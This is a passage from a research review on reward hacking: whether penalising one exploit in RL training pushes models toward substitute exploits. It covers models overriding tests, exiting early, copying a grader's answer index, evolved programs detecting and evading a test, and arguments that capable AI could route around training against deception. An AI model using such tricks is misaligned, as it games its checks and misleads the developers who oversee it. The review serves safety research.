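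When Wong and colleagues made 10 per cent of the labels wrong, exploitation did return in one penalty run, and it averaged 15 per cent across the runs. They attribute this to the size of the penalty, which was 3 points. A passing answer earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for correct formatting, so a penalized exploit kept 0.5, the same as an honest failure. If one exploit in ten escapes the penalty, exploits earn 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 points would lower that average to −0.1.

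Wong and colleagues also tried penalizing answers according to a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe labelled only about 80 per cent of answers correctly during training, but the exploitation rate stayed at about 0 per cent, with at most three exploits in any run. They suspect that the probe detected something that comes before an exploit. If so, the penalty may have acted on a feature that many exploits share, which would make it spread further than a penalty on one kind of behaviour. Wu (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, also tested a penalty based on the model's internal representations. It suppressed exploits more robustly when it was part of the training signal than when the same kind of signal only steered the model as it generated answers.

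### A penalty that covers one exploit out of several

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest direct test in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, because they deliberately left some exploits unpenalized and fully rewarded. They trained Qwen3-8B in the same number game, after fine-tuning it on the same data as Khalifa and colleagues. The fine-tuned model cheated in 4.7 per cent of its answers. In 2.0 per cent it replaced the check with one that always passes, in 1.6 per cent it removed only the part of the check that makes sure each number is used once, and in 0.8 per cent it changed the problem. Ward and colleagues penalized only the first of these exploits.

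The model completely stopped replacing the check. But in about 26 per cent of attempts it now removed the rule that each number be used once, roughly 16 times as often as at the start. The size of the penalty made little difference. In the experiment with wrong labels, a larger penalty should have helped because the errors were random and every exploit was equally likely to be penalised. Here one exploit was never penalised, so a larger penalty on another couldn't reduce the reward for the first.

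At the start, removing the rule was the most common unpenalized exploit. It was probably also the most similar to the penalized one, since both involve editing the same function in the same file. The penalty should therefore have spread to it more than to changing the problem, yet removing the rule increased the most. In this test, the reward for this exploit outweighed the spread of the penalty.

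Here too, the model could often succeed honestly before reinforcement learning. It could solve about 60 per cent of the problems in a version of the game that made cheating impossible. If training had kept the old ratio of honest successes to rule removals, the exploit would have ended up at less than 3 per cent. The most likely explanation for the higher actual rate is that the exploit makes problems easier, so it earns reward on many that the model can't solve honestly.

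The penalized model's behaviour on other programming tasks shows how far the effect of the penalty spread. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model cheated, combining all forms of cheating except the penalized one.

| Task and form of cheating | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, tests that always pass | 0.5 | 26.3 | 0.5 |
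| HumanEval, all other cheating | 1.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| LeetCode, tests that always pass | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| LeetCode, all other cheating | 11.5 | 43.7 | 38.9 |

The ban on replacing tests carried over to both new tasks almost perfectly, but it hardly reduced other kinds of cheating. (The trained columns average only three runs each and the margins are wide, so the small drop on LeetCode is weak evidence of a reduction.) Most of the other cheating on LeetCode was hard-coding the expected answers, which isn't possible in the number game, so the model had never practised it. Khalifa and colleagues found that their penalty greatly reduced this exploit. The two studies used different models and measured cheating differently, but the contrast is what we would expect if penalty and reward compete. A model penalised for every kind of cheating can learn to avoid cheating in general, but if one kind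 still earns full reward, the model can learn only to avoid a particular kind.

Ward and colleagues also compared the penalty with their proposed method, gradient routing, which leaves the reward unchanged. When a monitor flags a cheat, the update changes only a set of added neurons, which the researchers delete after training. With this method, the model replaced the check in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training, but the exploits that the penalty had not covered stayed rare. The model had little to gain from a second exploit because the first still worked. Penalizing the first exploit gave the model more to gain from the others.

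Deleting the added neurons brought cheating of all kinds down to 1.6 per cent, below where it had started. In some smaller experiments, the deletion also removed forms of cheating that the model had used throughout training but the monitor had never flagged. The exploits therefore seem to have shared much of their mechanism inside the network, and the penalty probably failed because the substitute was rewarded rather than because the exploits were unrelated. However, Ward and colleagues say they have limited evidence about the mechanism, and in one of the smaller experiments, swapping the flagged and unflagged forms left a model that cheated about 60 per cent of the time.

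Those smaller experiments used a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. It earns 1 point for the right answer and an unintended 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". With no penalty, the model came to use both "indeed" and "actually" often. When Ward and colleagues penalized all of these words except "indeed", it used "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, the unpenalized forms of cheating started in between 0.2 and 6.4 per cent of rollouts, and all became common. Even 0.2 per cent is about one rollout in 500, so training would have sampled them long before a penalty on similar behaviour could make them rare.

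These results show that an unpenalised exploit can replace a penalised one, but not how often this happens. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they chose environments where penalising some exploits would lead to others. The choice of model may also matter, since GPT-OSS models took up new exploits more readily than Qwen 3 models in EleutherAI's tests. If penalties spread between exploits the way rewards do, they may spread further in GPT-OSS than they did in Qwen3-8B.

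### Retraining the reward on known exploits

Armstrong wanted a system to learn the general rule from its patches. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The policy could therefore gain from any habit that the reward model overrated. Every few steps, another language model read a sample of the replies and could write a penalty for a bad habit that seemed to earn reward. It found 20 such habits, including asking several questions at once.

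Baldo and colleagues then used these habits to improve the reward model. They made about 15,000 pairs of replies. Each pair had a high-scoring reply with none of the habits and a worse reply with at least one. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy on it without penalties.

The policy still learned to exploit the reward. Its score from the reward model kept rising, while its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, rose and then fell, as it had with the original reward model. Most of the bad habits in this run were different from the first 20. This supports Arbital's objection at a scale far beyond a few labelled examples. It also tests the objection directly, because the new habits earned reward and had no penalty. However, the generalization had to happen in the reward model, so the experiment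 doesn't show how far a penalty would have spread inside the policy.

When Baldo and colleagues trained on the reward model alone in the original experiment, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In the run with penalties, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening, so any penalties already in force had evidently not spread to it. The growing list of penalties was still useful. Late in training, the policy trained with it averaged 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 for the policy trained on the reward model alone.

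## What happened when exploits were blocked and the search went on

Most of the penalties discussed so far applied from the first step of reinforcement learning. But designers often notice an exploit only after a system has come to depend on it, then block it and search again. Some of the oldest cases involve programs that used neither neural networks nor gradients.

### Eurisko's two fleets

In 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won a national tournament of the wargame Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic warships, and more than 100 pages of rules set out the costs and trade-offs. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could include up to 100 ships, so neither people nor computers could check every design, which made the game a rich domain in Arbital's sense.

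In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains how the program searched. It began with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, altered features such as their number and weaponry, and simulated battles between the new fleet and earlier ones. After each battle, it compared the two fleets, proposed general design rules that would favour the winner, and used those rules to guide later changes. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of computing and removed rules that seemed mistaken. He credited 60 per cent of the victory to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

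Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It also exploited gaps in the rules. One tiny ship was so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would effectively start again. The rules also kept fuel tankers behind the lines. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tankers, so damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones.

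The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They prohibited repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless, and they slowed the swapping of places. In a companion paper, Lenat says the changes created more loopholes than they removed. For example, a damaged ship would have reduced the agility of the whole fleet, so under the new rules the fleet did better if such a ship sank itself. Eurisko designed another fleet and won again.

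A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offers Eurisko as a real case of a patched system finding a nearby unblocked strategy. The organizers blocked the known loopholes, and Eurisko found others. But the second fleet was very different from the first, since most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. The link between the two fleets was a rule Eurisko had learned in the first search, that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one. Using this rule, it quickly designed a ship with almost no defences that had a key role in the second fleet.

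Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year, Eurisko could not have found a winning design in that time. The first search therefore made it possible to find the second fleet in time, although the two fleets looked very different.

The tournament didn't test patching alone. Besides closing loopholes, the organizers made large weapons much cheaper, and the program had help with its search. There was also only one round of patches. According to Johnson, the organizers said they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko won in 1983. Lenat didn't enter, so nobody found out whether a second round would have worked.

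### Falling poles and programs that play dead

Evolutionary algorithms copy candidate designs with random changes, score the copies and breed from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose algorithms surprised them. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, made of blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some new creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. Each was a long pole with a heavy top, and it fell head first, which swung the bottom of the pole into the air.

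The second exploit kept the tall body and added only the movement that the new score required, which is very close to what the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

Karl Sims had dealt with a similar problem more successfully. He wanted creatures that could walk and scored them by their average speed over the ground, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Sims removed the advantage of being tall by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that a tall body had no stored energy left to exploit. Krcah's fix instead changed the part of the body he measured, which left tall bodies a new way to score.

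Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster. At first, the system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test's inputs never changed and the programs had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards.

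Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The two earlier fixes measured replication only in the test, but Ofria needed to control it outside the test. When a penalty applies to a visible sign of cheating, the nearest substitute may be the same cheating without the sign.

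Further exploits aren't inevitable. In the video game NERO, evolved robots learned to climb walls by wiggling, which a bug in the game engine made possible. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, once made a sorting program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In other projects, it deleted the files that held the correct answers and evaded a limit on processor use by producing programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring or restrictions on the programs eventually solved the problem in all these cases.

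The 32 stories are a self-described "greatest hits" collection, chosen from about 90 submissions. They show that a fix can lead to a related exploit, but not how often this happens.

### How these searches compare with gradient training

Like a policy gradient method, an evolutionary algorithm can score only what it has already produced. Krcah's algorithm could not predict that a falling pole would do well under the new score, so a mutant had to fall that way before the algorithm could favour it. Successful designs then spread through the population, much as rewarded behaviour becomes more probable in a policy. Eurisko simulated battles in advance, which is closer to planning, but it also had to try a design before it could evaluate it.

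Such a search can find exploits without foresight. Eurisko rated its own rules, and Johnson describes one whose rating kept rising even though it did nothing useful. The rule found the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

A major difference is that evolved designs are usually separate from one another. Deleting one of Ofria's programs had no direct effect on similar programs, so a penalty couldn't spread to a substitute as it can in a neural network.

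Krcah's creatures also had no pretraining. Both jumping and falling over had to evolve from scratch, and falling over was easier. Patches may work better on a pretrained language model, at least for tasks that it can already do honestly. Krcah seems to have started new runs after changing the score. If so, the falling pole was easy to reach from random bodies, and its resemblance to the tower doesn't show that it developed from the tower.

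FunSearch, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search for mathematical constructions, uses a pretrained language model to write variations on the best programs found so far, and an evaluator runs and scores them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, on the exploits the team saw over time. Some programs altered their inputs, and others returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected real ones. FunSearch also found where the evaluator stored the correct answer in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. Novikov doesn't say which of these exploits appeared after an earlier one was blocked, but the list suggests that many substitutes may be available when the candidate is a program that the evaluator has to run.

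### Patched games

*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, contains 26 stories. Many are about reinforcement learning, including some in which agents found new exploits after a patch.

In one experiment, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The first version had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so they always won. The designers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then learned the kind of strategies the designers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and using ramps to get over walls.

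Later the agents found flaws in the simulated physics. The seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the hiders' shelter, which worked because an agent could push itself along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps through the boundary wall so that the seekers couldn't use them. The fix had stopped the original exploit but didn't cover these other exploits. Competition between the teams probably mattered too, since each improvement by one side gave the other more to gain from a new trick.

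Another story comes from combat exercises based on the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. In the other exploit, agents left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well on their behalf.

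Dharna and colleagues describe the agents as finding the second exploit after the designers had patched the first. But Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, places the second exploit in the "first experiments", which didn't use the reward for damage. The two exploits may therefore have arisen in separate experiments. If so, they show that one game can have several exploits, but not that blocking one led to the other.

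In some cases, a single fix was enough. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward for screens that looked new, so it stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers. After its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent explored the rest of the map. In a nuclear fusion experiment, an agent learned to stabilize a reactor's plasma by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under dangerous strain. The researchers removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and it learned to stabilize the plasma without them. In both cases, the agent had an acceptable way to earn its reward once the exploit was gone.

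### A coding model with three exploits

The most direct test in a pretrained language model comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. Beigi, Jin and Huang used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on about 3,200 programming problems, rewarding each answer for the fraction of tests it passed. The tests had three known weaknesses: an answer could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail it, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The prompt mentioned none of these. A complete set of tests supplied the true reward, and the researchers counted an answer as a cheat if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

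The share of answers that passed the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent around step 100 and later fell to 12 per cent. The cheating rate passed 25 per cent at about step 164 and eventually approached 65 per cent. At about step 180, when the rate was 40 per cent, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

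| Reward after step 180 | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Only the equality exploit still works | 61% after 60 steps |
| Only the configuration-file exploit still works | 54% after 60 steps |
| Only the early-exit exploit still works | 49% after 60 steps |
| All three exploits blocked | Not given |
| True reward | 6% within 20 steps, then 3% |
| True reward for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Back up from 3% to 25% in 22 steps |
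| Random reward | 4% to 7% |

When two exploits were blocked, the model switched to the third, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the cheats in each of these copies. They cheated at rates not far below the 65 per cent that the model approached with all three exploits available, so blocking two of them prevented little of the cheating. As the KL account of training predicts, the freed probability went to behaviour that the model already produced and that still earned reward. The model could also have solved the problems honestly, but it had never solved much more than half of them, while an exploit of the tests can work on almost any problem.

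It isn't clear what the other 9 to 15 per cent of the cheats were. By definition they passed the flawed tests, which should have rejected the two blocked exploits. The patches may have been imperfect, or some wrong programs may have passed because the tests were incomplete. The model may also have found an exploit that wasn't on the researchers' list.

The tests had been open to all three exploits for 180 steps before the researchers blocked any of them, so the surviving exploit was not a new discovery. Even if it made up only a tenth of the cheating at that point, it would have appeared in about one attempt in 25, and training would have sampled it almost immediately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trained policy will switch between exploits within its reach, but it doesn't test whether training can find a new one once the known ones stop working. The experiment by Ward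 and colleagues has the same limitation, because their model already used the substitute before reinforcement learning.

The copy with all three exploits blocked could have tested this. A high cheating rate would have suggested that training had found a new exploit, and a low rate would have suggested that patching every known exploit can work, at least for a while. But Beigi and colleagues report only a probe score for this copy. The probe shows the model a fixed set of cheating programs and measures how often it recognizes that a program is wrong, that the tests would accept it, and why. The copy scored 0.73, about the same as the copy trained on the true reward, which cheated in 3 per cent of attempts. A copy that continued with the original tests scored 0.78. The score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

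They ran these branches on only one model. In ordinary training on the flawed tests, a 7-billion-parameter version of the model reached a cheating rate of 48 per cent, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached only 8 per cent. A model that small might not have had a second exploit ready when the first was blocked.

### When the loophole comes back

Training on the true reward quickly suppressed the cheating but didn't return the model to its original state. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, the model reached a cheating rate of 25 per cent more than seven times as fast as it had the first time. Beigi and colleagues connect this with the probe score, which had hardly changed during the 80 steps of honest training. On their account, the model had stopped using the exploits but could still recognize them.

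A simpler explanation may be that the model was still cheating in 3 per cent of attempts when the flawed tests returned. If training follows the plain gradient, with one exploit, one alternative and a constant extra reward for the exploit, then an exploit that takes 22 steps to grow from 3 to 25 per cent would take 164 steps to grow from about 0.4 to 25 per cent. So if the untrained model cheated about once in 250 attempts, the remaining 3 per cent could account for the whole difference. GRPO doesn't follow the plain gradient exactly, so this is only a rough check.

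Under either explanation, if developers fix a flawed set of tests and later introduce another set with the same flaw, they should expect the exploit to return in much less time than it took to appear originally.

The result for random rewards is harder to explain, because random rewards favour no behaviour on average and so shouldn't by themselves reduce cheating from 40 per cent to between 4 and 7 per cent. Something else, such as a KL penalty, may have been pulling the model back toward its starting point. If so, it may also have contributed to the fall in cheating under the true reward.

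### One patch after another

Beigi and colleagues blocked two exploits at once and didn't go on to block the third. Baldo and colleagues came closer to repeated patching in their counselling experiment. But when a new exploit appears after a patch, the patch may not be the cause. The counselling model's habit of opening with "Okay", for example, spread with or without the earlier penalties, so it probably wasn't a substitute for anything those penalties had suppressed. The hide-and-seek agents might likewise have learned to ride on boxes if the playground had been enclosed from the start.

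Copying a model, as Beigi and colleagues did, helps with this problem because the copies start with the same behavior and differ only in their later training, so it is reasonable to attribute a large difference between them to the reward. The cause is also fairly clear when an exploit raises the score only under the new rules. Swinging a foot into the air did not help Krcah's creatures until Krcah changed the score to stop them from being towers.

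## Trained policies that plan while they act

Krcah's creatures and the retrained coding model found their substitutes over many rounds of scoring. A trained policy that has learned to plan may find one without further training, just as a person can try the window when the door is locked.

### How training can produce a search

A policy gradient reinforces everything the policy wrote in a successful rollout, including the reasoning before the action. Suppose the agent with the test suite lists three ways to get a pass, predicts what each would do, and picks the most promising. If the tests pass, the update strengthens both the chosen option and the habit of listing and comparing options. The agent can use the same habit on the next task, which will call for different options. Comparing options therefore earns reward on many tasks, as overriding run_tests() did, while any one option may earn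 it on only a few.

Hubinger and colleagues give a more general reason to expect learned search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose that training supplies P bits in total, and that there are N kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the policy for each kind of task. It can also spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the policy acts. Each kind of task then gets

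(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N kinds of task, but a search built into the policy works at full strength on every one. If a search with x bits of strength takes f(x) bits of tuning to build, building it helps more than tuning for each kind of task separately when N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, a 20-bit search can pick out one option from about a million. If it takes 10,000 bits to build, it helps more once there are more than 500 kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it suggests that varied work, such as fixing a different program each time, favours policies that search.

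They also describe an obstacle, which is that gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time and so will usually reach a search algorithm only if half-built versions already improve the score. A search may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Memory should help, because a network that can store intermediate results can run a longer computation. Language models seem well placed to learn search. Their pretraining text contains many examples of people weighing up alternatives, so they don't have to learn the procedure from scratch, and their written reasoning serves as a memory.

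### A network that finds a way around walls

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of what its moves would do.

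Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the network's activations and predict where the agent would later walk and push each box. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes. They edited the activations to mark the short path as unused and to start the agent on the long one. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits. Similar edits to the planned route of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

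In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same design. Certain channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will move that way. The weights between channels extend a route one step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value, and the same weights carry it back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets an alternative emerge. If two good routes remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

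Bush and colleagues let the agent take its first step, then added a wall across the route it was planning to use, a kind of change that had never occurred in its training. In all five examples they show, the agent dropped the blocked route and formed another, with no change to its weights. Five hand-made levels can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a trained network can switch to a new plan within a single attempt when its first is blocked.

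The agent was less reliable when the researchers removed a wall and opened a shorter route. It switched to the new route in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. If other agents work this way, an agent with a working exploit may not look for a second one until somebody blocks the first.

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well, because the network's internal layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. The nearest unblocked strategy argument doesn't depend on the answer, since an agent that compares its options in writing can also find a way around a block.

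### Why a clean training run is weaker evidence

If an exploit never appears in a training run, we can infer a likely upper limit on its rate, but only for the situations that training contained. Suppose an agent could edit the test files throughout training and never overwrote the program that reports the results. If the developers then make the test files read-only, the agent gets an error message it has never seen before, and the training run doesn't show how often it would respond by overwriting that program.

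Once the edit is blocked, an agent with only habits might repeat it or give up, while an agent that compares options has a reason to consider the next one and might overwrite the reporter in, perhaps, one attempt out of 20. The two agents could have identical training records, because those records show only how often each overwrites the reporter while an easier exploit still works. Developers would learn more by blocking the easy exploit and watching what a copy of the agent does with its weights frozen. If training continued, a successful way around the block would earn reward and become more common.

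An agent of this kind is still more limited than the planner in the original argument, which compares all its options. A language model can compare only the options that come up in its reasoning, and it samples its reasoning just as it samples its actions, so pretraining still affects which substitutes it can reach. But it can choose a substitute it was never rewarded for, as long as the substitute comes up once in its reasoning and the model predicts that it will work.

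### What a planning policy pursues

The Sokoban network ignores a route's length when it assigns the route a value, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter routes earned more. It normally takes the shorter route because its search completes that one first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a trained network can plan by a criterion that differs from its reward.

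Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Its two main premises are that reward acts on a policy only through the update, which strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and that early in training these computations are about the task. Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's early decisions depend on what it notices about trash and bins, so training strengthens computations about those things. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but it has never earned reward by acting on that knowledge. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

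Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for reward must produce an agent that wants reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

The best-known objection comes from the pseudonymous writer gwern. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay is about policy gradients, so examples from other algorithms don't refute it. For language models, the essay's weaker point is its premise about early training. A pretrained model has already learned what reward is, so its first rollouts can include the thought "this will score well", and training can strengthen that thought like any other. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking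 more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

The evidence is mixed. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude by stages into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. In a 2026 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew during training. This result is some evidence against Turner's position, although a model can aim to satisfy a grader without caring about the number the grader produces.

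The nearest unblocked strategy argument can apply to agents that don't want reward. Turner expects training to produce agents that "intelligently optimize" for things like putting trash away, and such agents can also search for a way around an obstacle. The agent's aim affects which obstacles matter to it. If the developers make the test files read-only, an agent that wants the tests to pass might edit the helper file instead. An agent that wants reward might do the same or alter the stored score. An agent that wants working code doesn't need to edit the test files, but it might look for a way around a different block, such as a missing permission that stops it from installing a library.

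### Searching around a trained prohibition

Walls and read-only files constrain an agent from outside, but training can also teach the agent itself to avoid something. Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, argues that general problem-solving will tend to get around that too. Soares's example is an AI trained not to deceive its developers. Deceptiveness, Soares writes, "is not a simple property of thoughts". If deceiving the developers would advance the AI's objectives, that fact about the world stays true however many deceptive thoughts they penalize. An AI that is good at exploiting useful facts in general will tend to exploit this one.

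The argument needs three premises:

- The AI has an objective that deception would serve.
- It solves problems by general methods, which also work on problems it hasn't met before.
- Training against deception makes certain lines of thought difficult but leaves the objective as it was.

On these premises, a trained aversion blocks one route but leaves the target in place, like a wall in Sokoban. The developers can't easily remove the skills that would get the AI around it, because useful work also requires noticing obstacles, thinking about them further and looking at problems in new ways. The AI might combine such steps into a deceptive plan even though no single step resembles the thoughts that training penalized.

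The best reply is to deny the last premise. Training might teach the AI to care about not misleading people. The AI would then use its search to enforce the prohibition, looking for misleading effects in its own plans and rejecting any plan that had them, however innocent each step looked. In Sokoban terms, training would have moved the target instead of adding a wall. Commenters on the post disagree about how likely this is. One commenter hopes that such robust honesty is natural enough for a system to learn, but understands Soares to hold that nobody knows how to give an AI any goal so deeply and generally.

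A policy may be more likely to get around a trained aversion when its search is stronger and the aversion is narrower. The penalty experiments suggest that training can produce both narrow and broad aversions. The model that Ward and colleagues penalized for one exploit went on cheating in other ways, as if the penalty had blocked that exploit without changing the model's aim. The model that Khalifa and colleagues penalized for every kind of cheating also cheated less elsewhere, which looks more like a change of aim. But neither experiment involved an agent that could search at length for alternatives, so they don't test Soares's prediction about more capable systems.

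### How far language models search

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang blocked two of their model's three exploits partway through training. The model's ability to recognize the surviving exploit rose before its use of that exploit did, by 12, 15 or 17 training steps depending on which one survived. This lead doesn't show that the model was planning its next move. The model wrote a single answer to each problem, and nobody told it that the reward had changed, so it couldn't discover the block during an attempt. The switch had to come from updates to its weights.

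Other results suggest that this recognition contributes to cheating. Beigi and colleagues identified directions in the model's activations that correspond to judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and spotting an exploit. Removing all three lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. The edit also made ordinary failures more common, so it didn't affect cheating alone. The model also became clearer about what it was doing as training progressed. At step 40, it defended 82 per cent of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended 14 per cent and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong.

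*Reward Hacking Benchmark* is a better test of search at run time, because the models have fixed weights but can explore and react to what they find. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks to complete with files and a command line. Extracting certain records from a large log, for example, takes about eight commands if done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the answers in two commands. Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 per cent of the runs with exploits included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

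Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, verifying each step, randomizing intermediate results and making the grading stricter. The share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent). Without the index, o3 completed the log task as intended. If the models had always found another exploit, the rate would have stayed near 6.5 per cent, so the strongest form of the nearest unblocked strategy argument is wrong for these models and tasks.

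Fixed rules classify the exploits, so the count might have missed unfamiliar substitutes. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits. With a sample that small, up to about 6 per cent of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, a rate as large as the whole reduction.

The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, which require more honest work but offer the same opportunities to cheat. The median honest success took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the original versions. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The table gives exploit rates for seven of them. The last column gives a rough estimate of what the rate would be if the chance of cheating at each tool call stayed the same and only the number of calls increased.

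| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Expected from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

Thaman's explanation is that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complicated enough, as a planner that weighs effort would. But for the three models that cheated most, the extra tool calls could account for the whole increase in cheating. This explanation has more support among the models that rarely cheated, since their rates rose by more than the extra calls would predict. But their rates on the standard tasks are based on very few cases, and the increases for the two Claude models aren't statistically significant on their own.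 All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents are much more capable.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which Yudelson and Ivanov trained to cheat, show that a model can search for a strategy without searching very far. When GPT-OSS-120B cheated, it usually considered an honest solution first, then wrote something like "but we can cheat" and reasoned at length about how to do so. In a maze task that wasn't part of the training, it could have looked through the files and found exploitable code that set its reward. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the code successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models took the highest-reward action if they came across it, but they seldom explored enough to do so.

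In these tasks the models had the skill to use an exploit but made too little effort to find one. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight length penalty during training may have discouraged exploration. If so, models could start finding exploits when developers reward longer, more thorough work.

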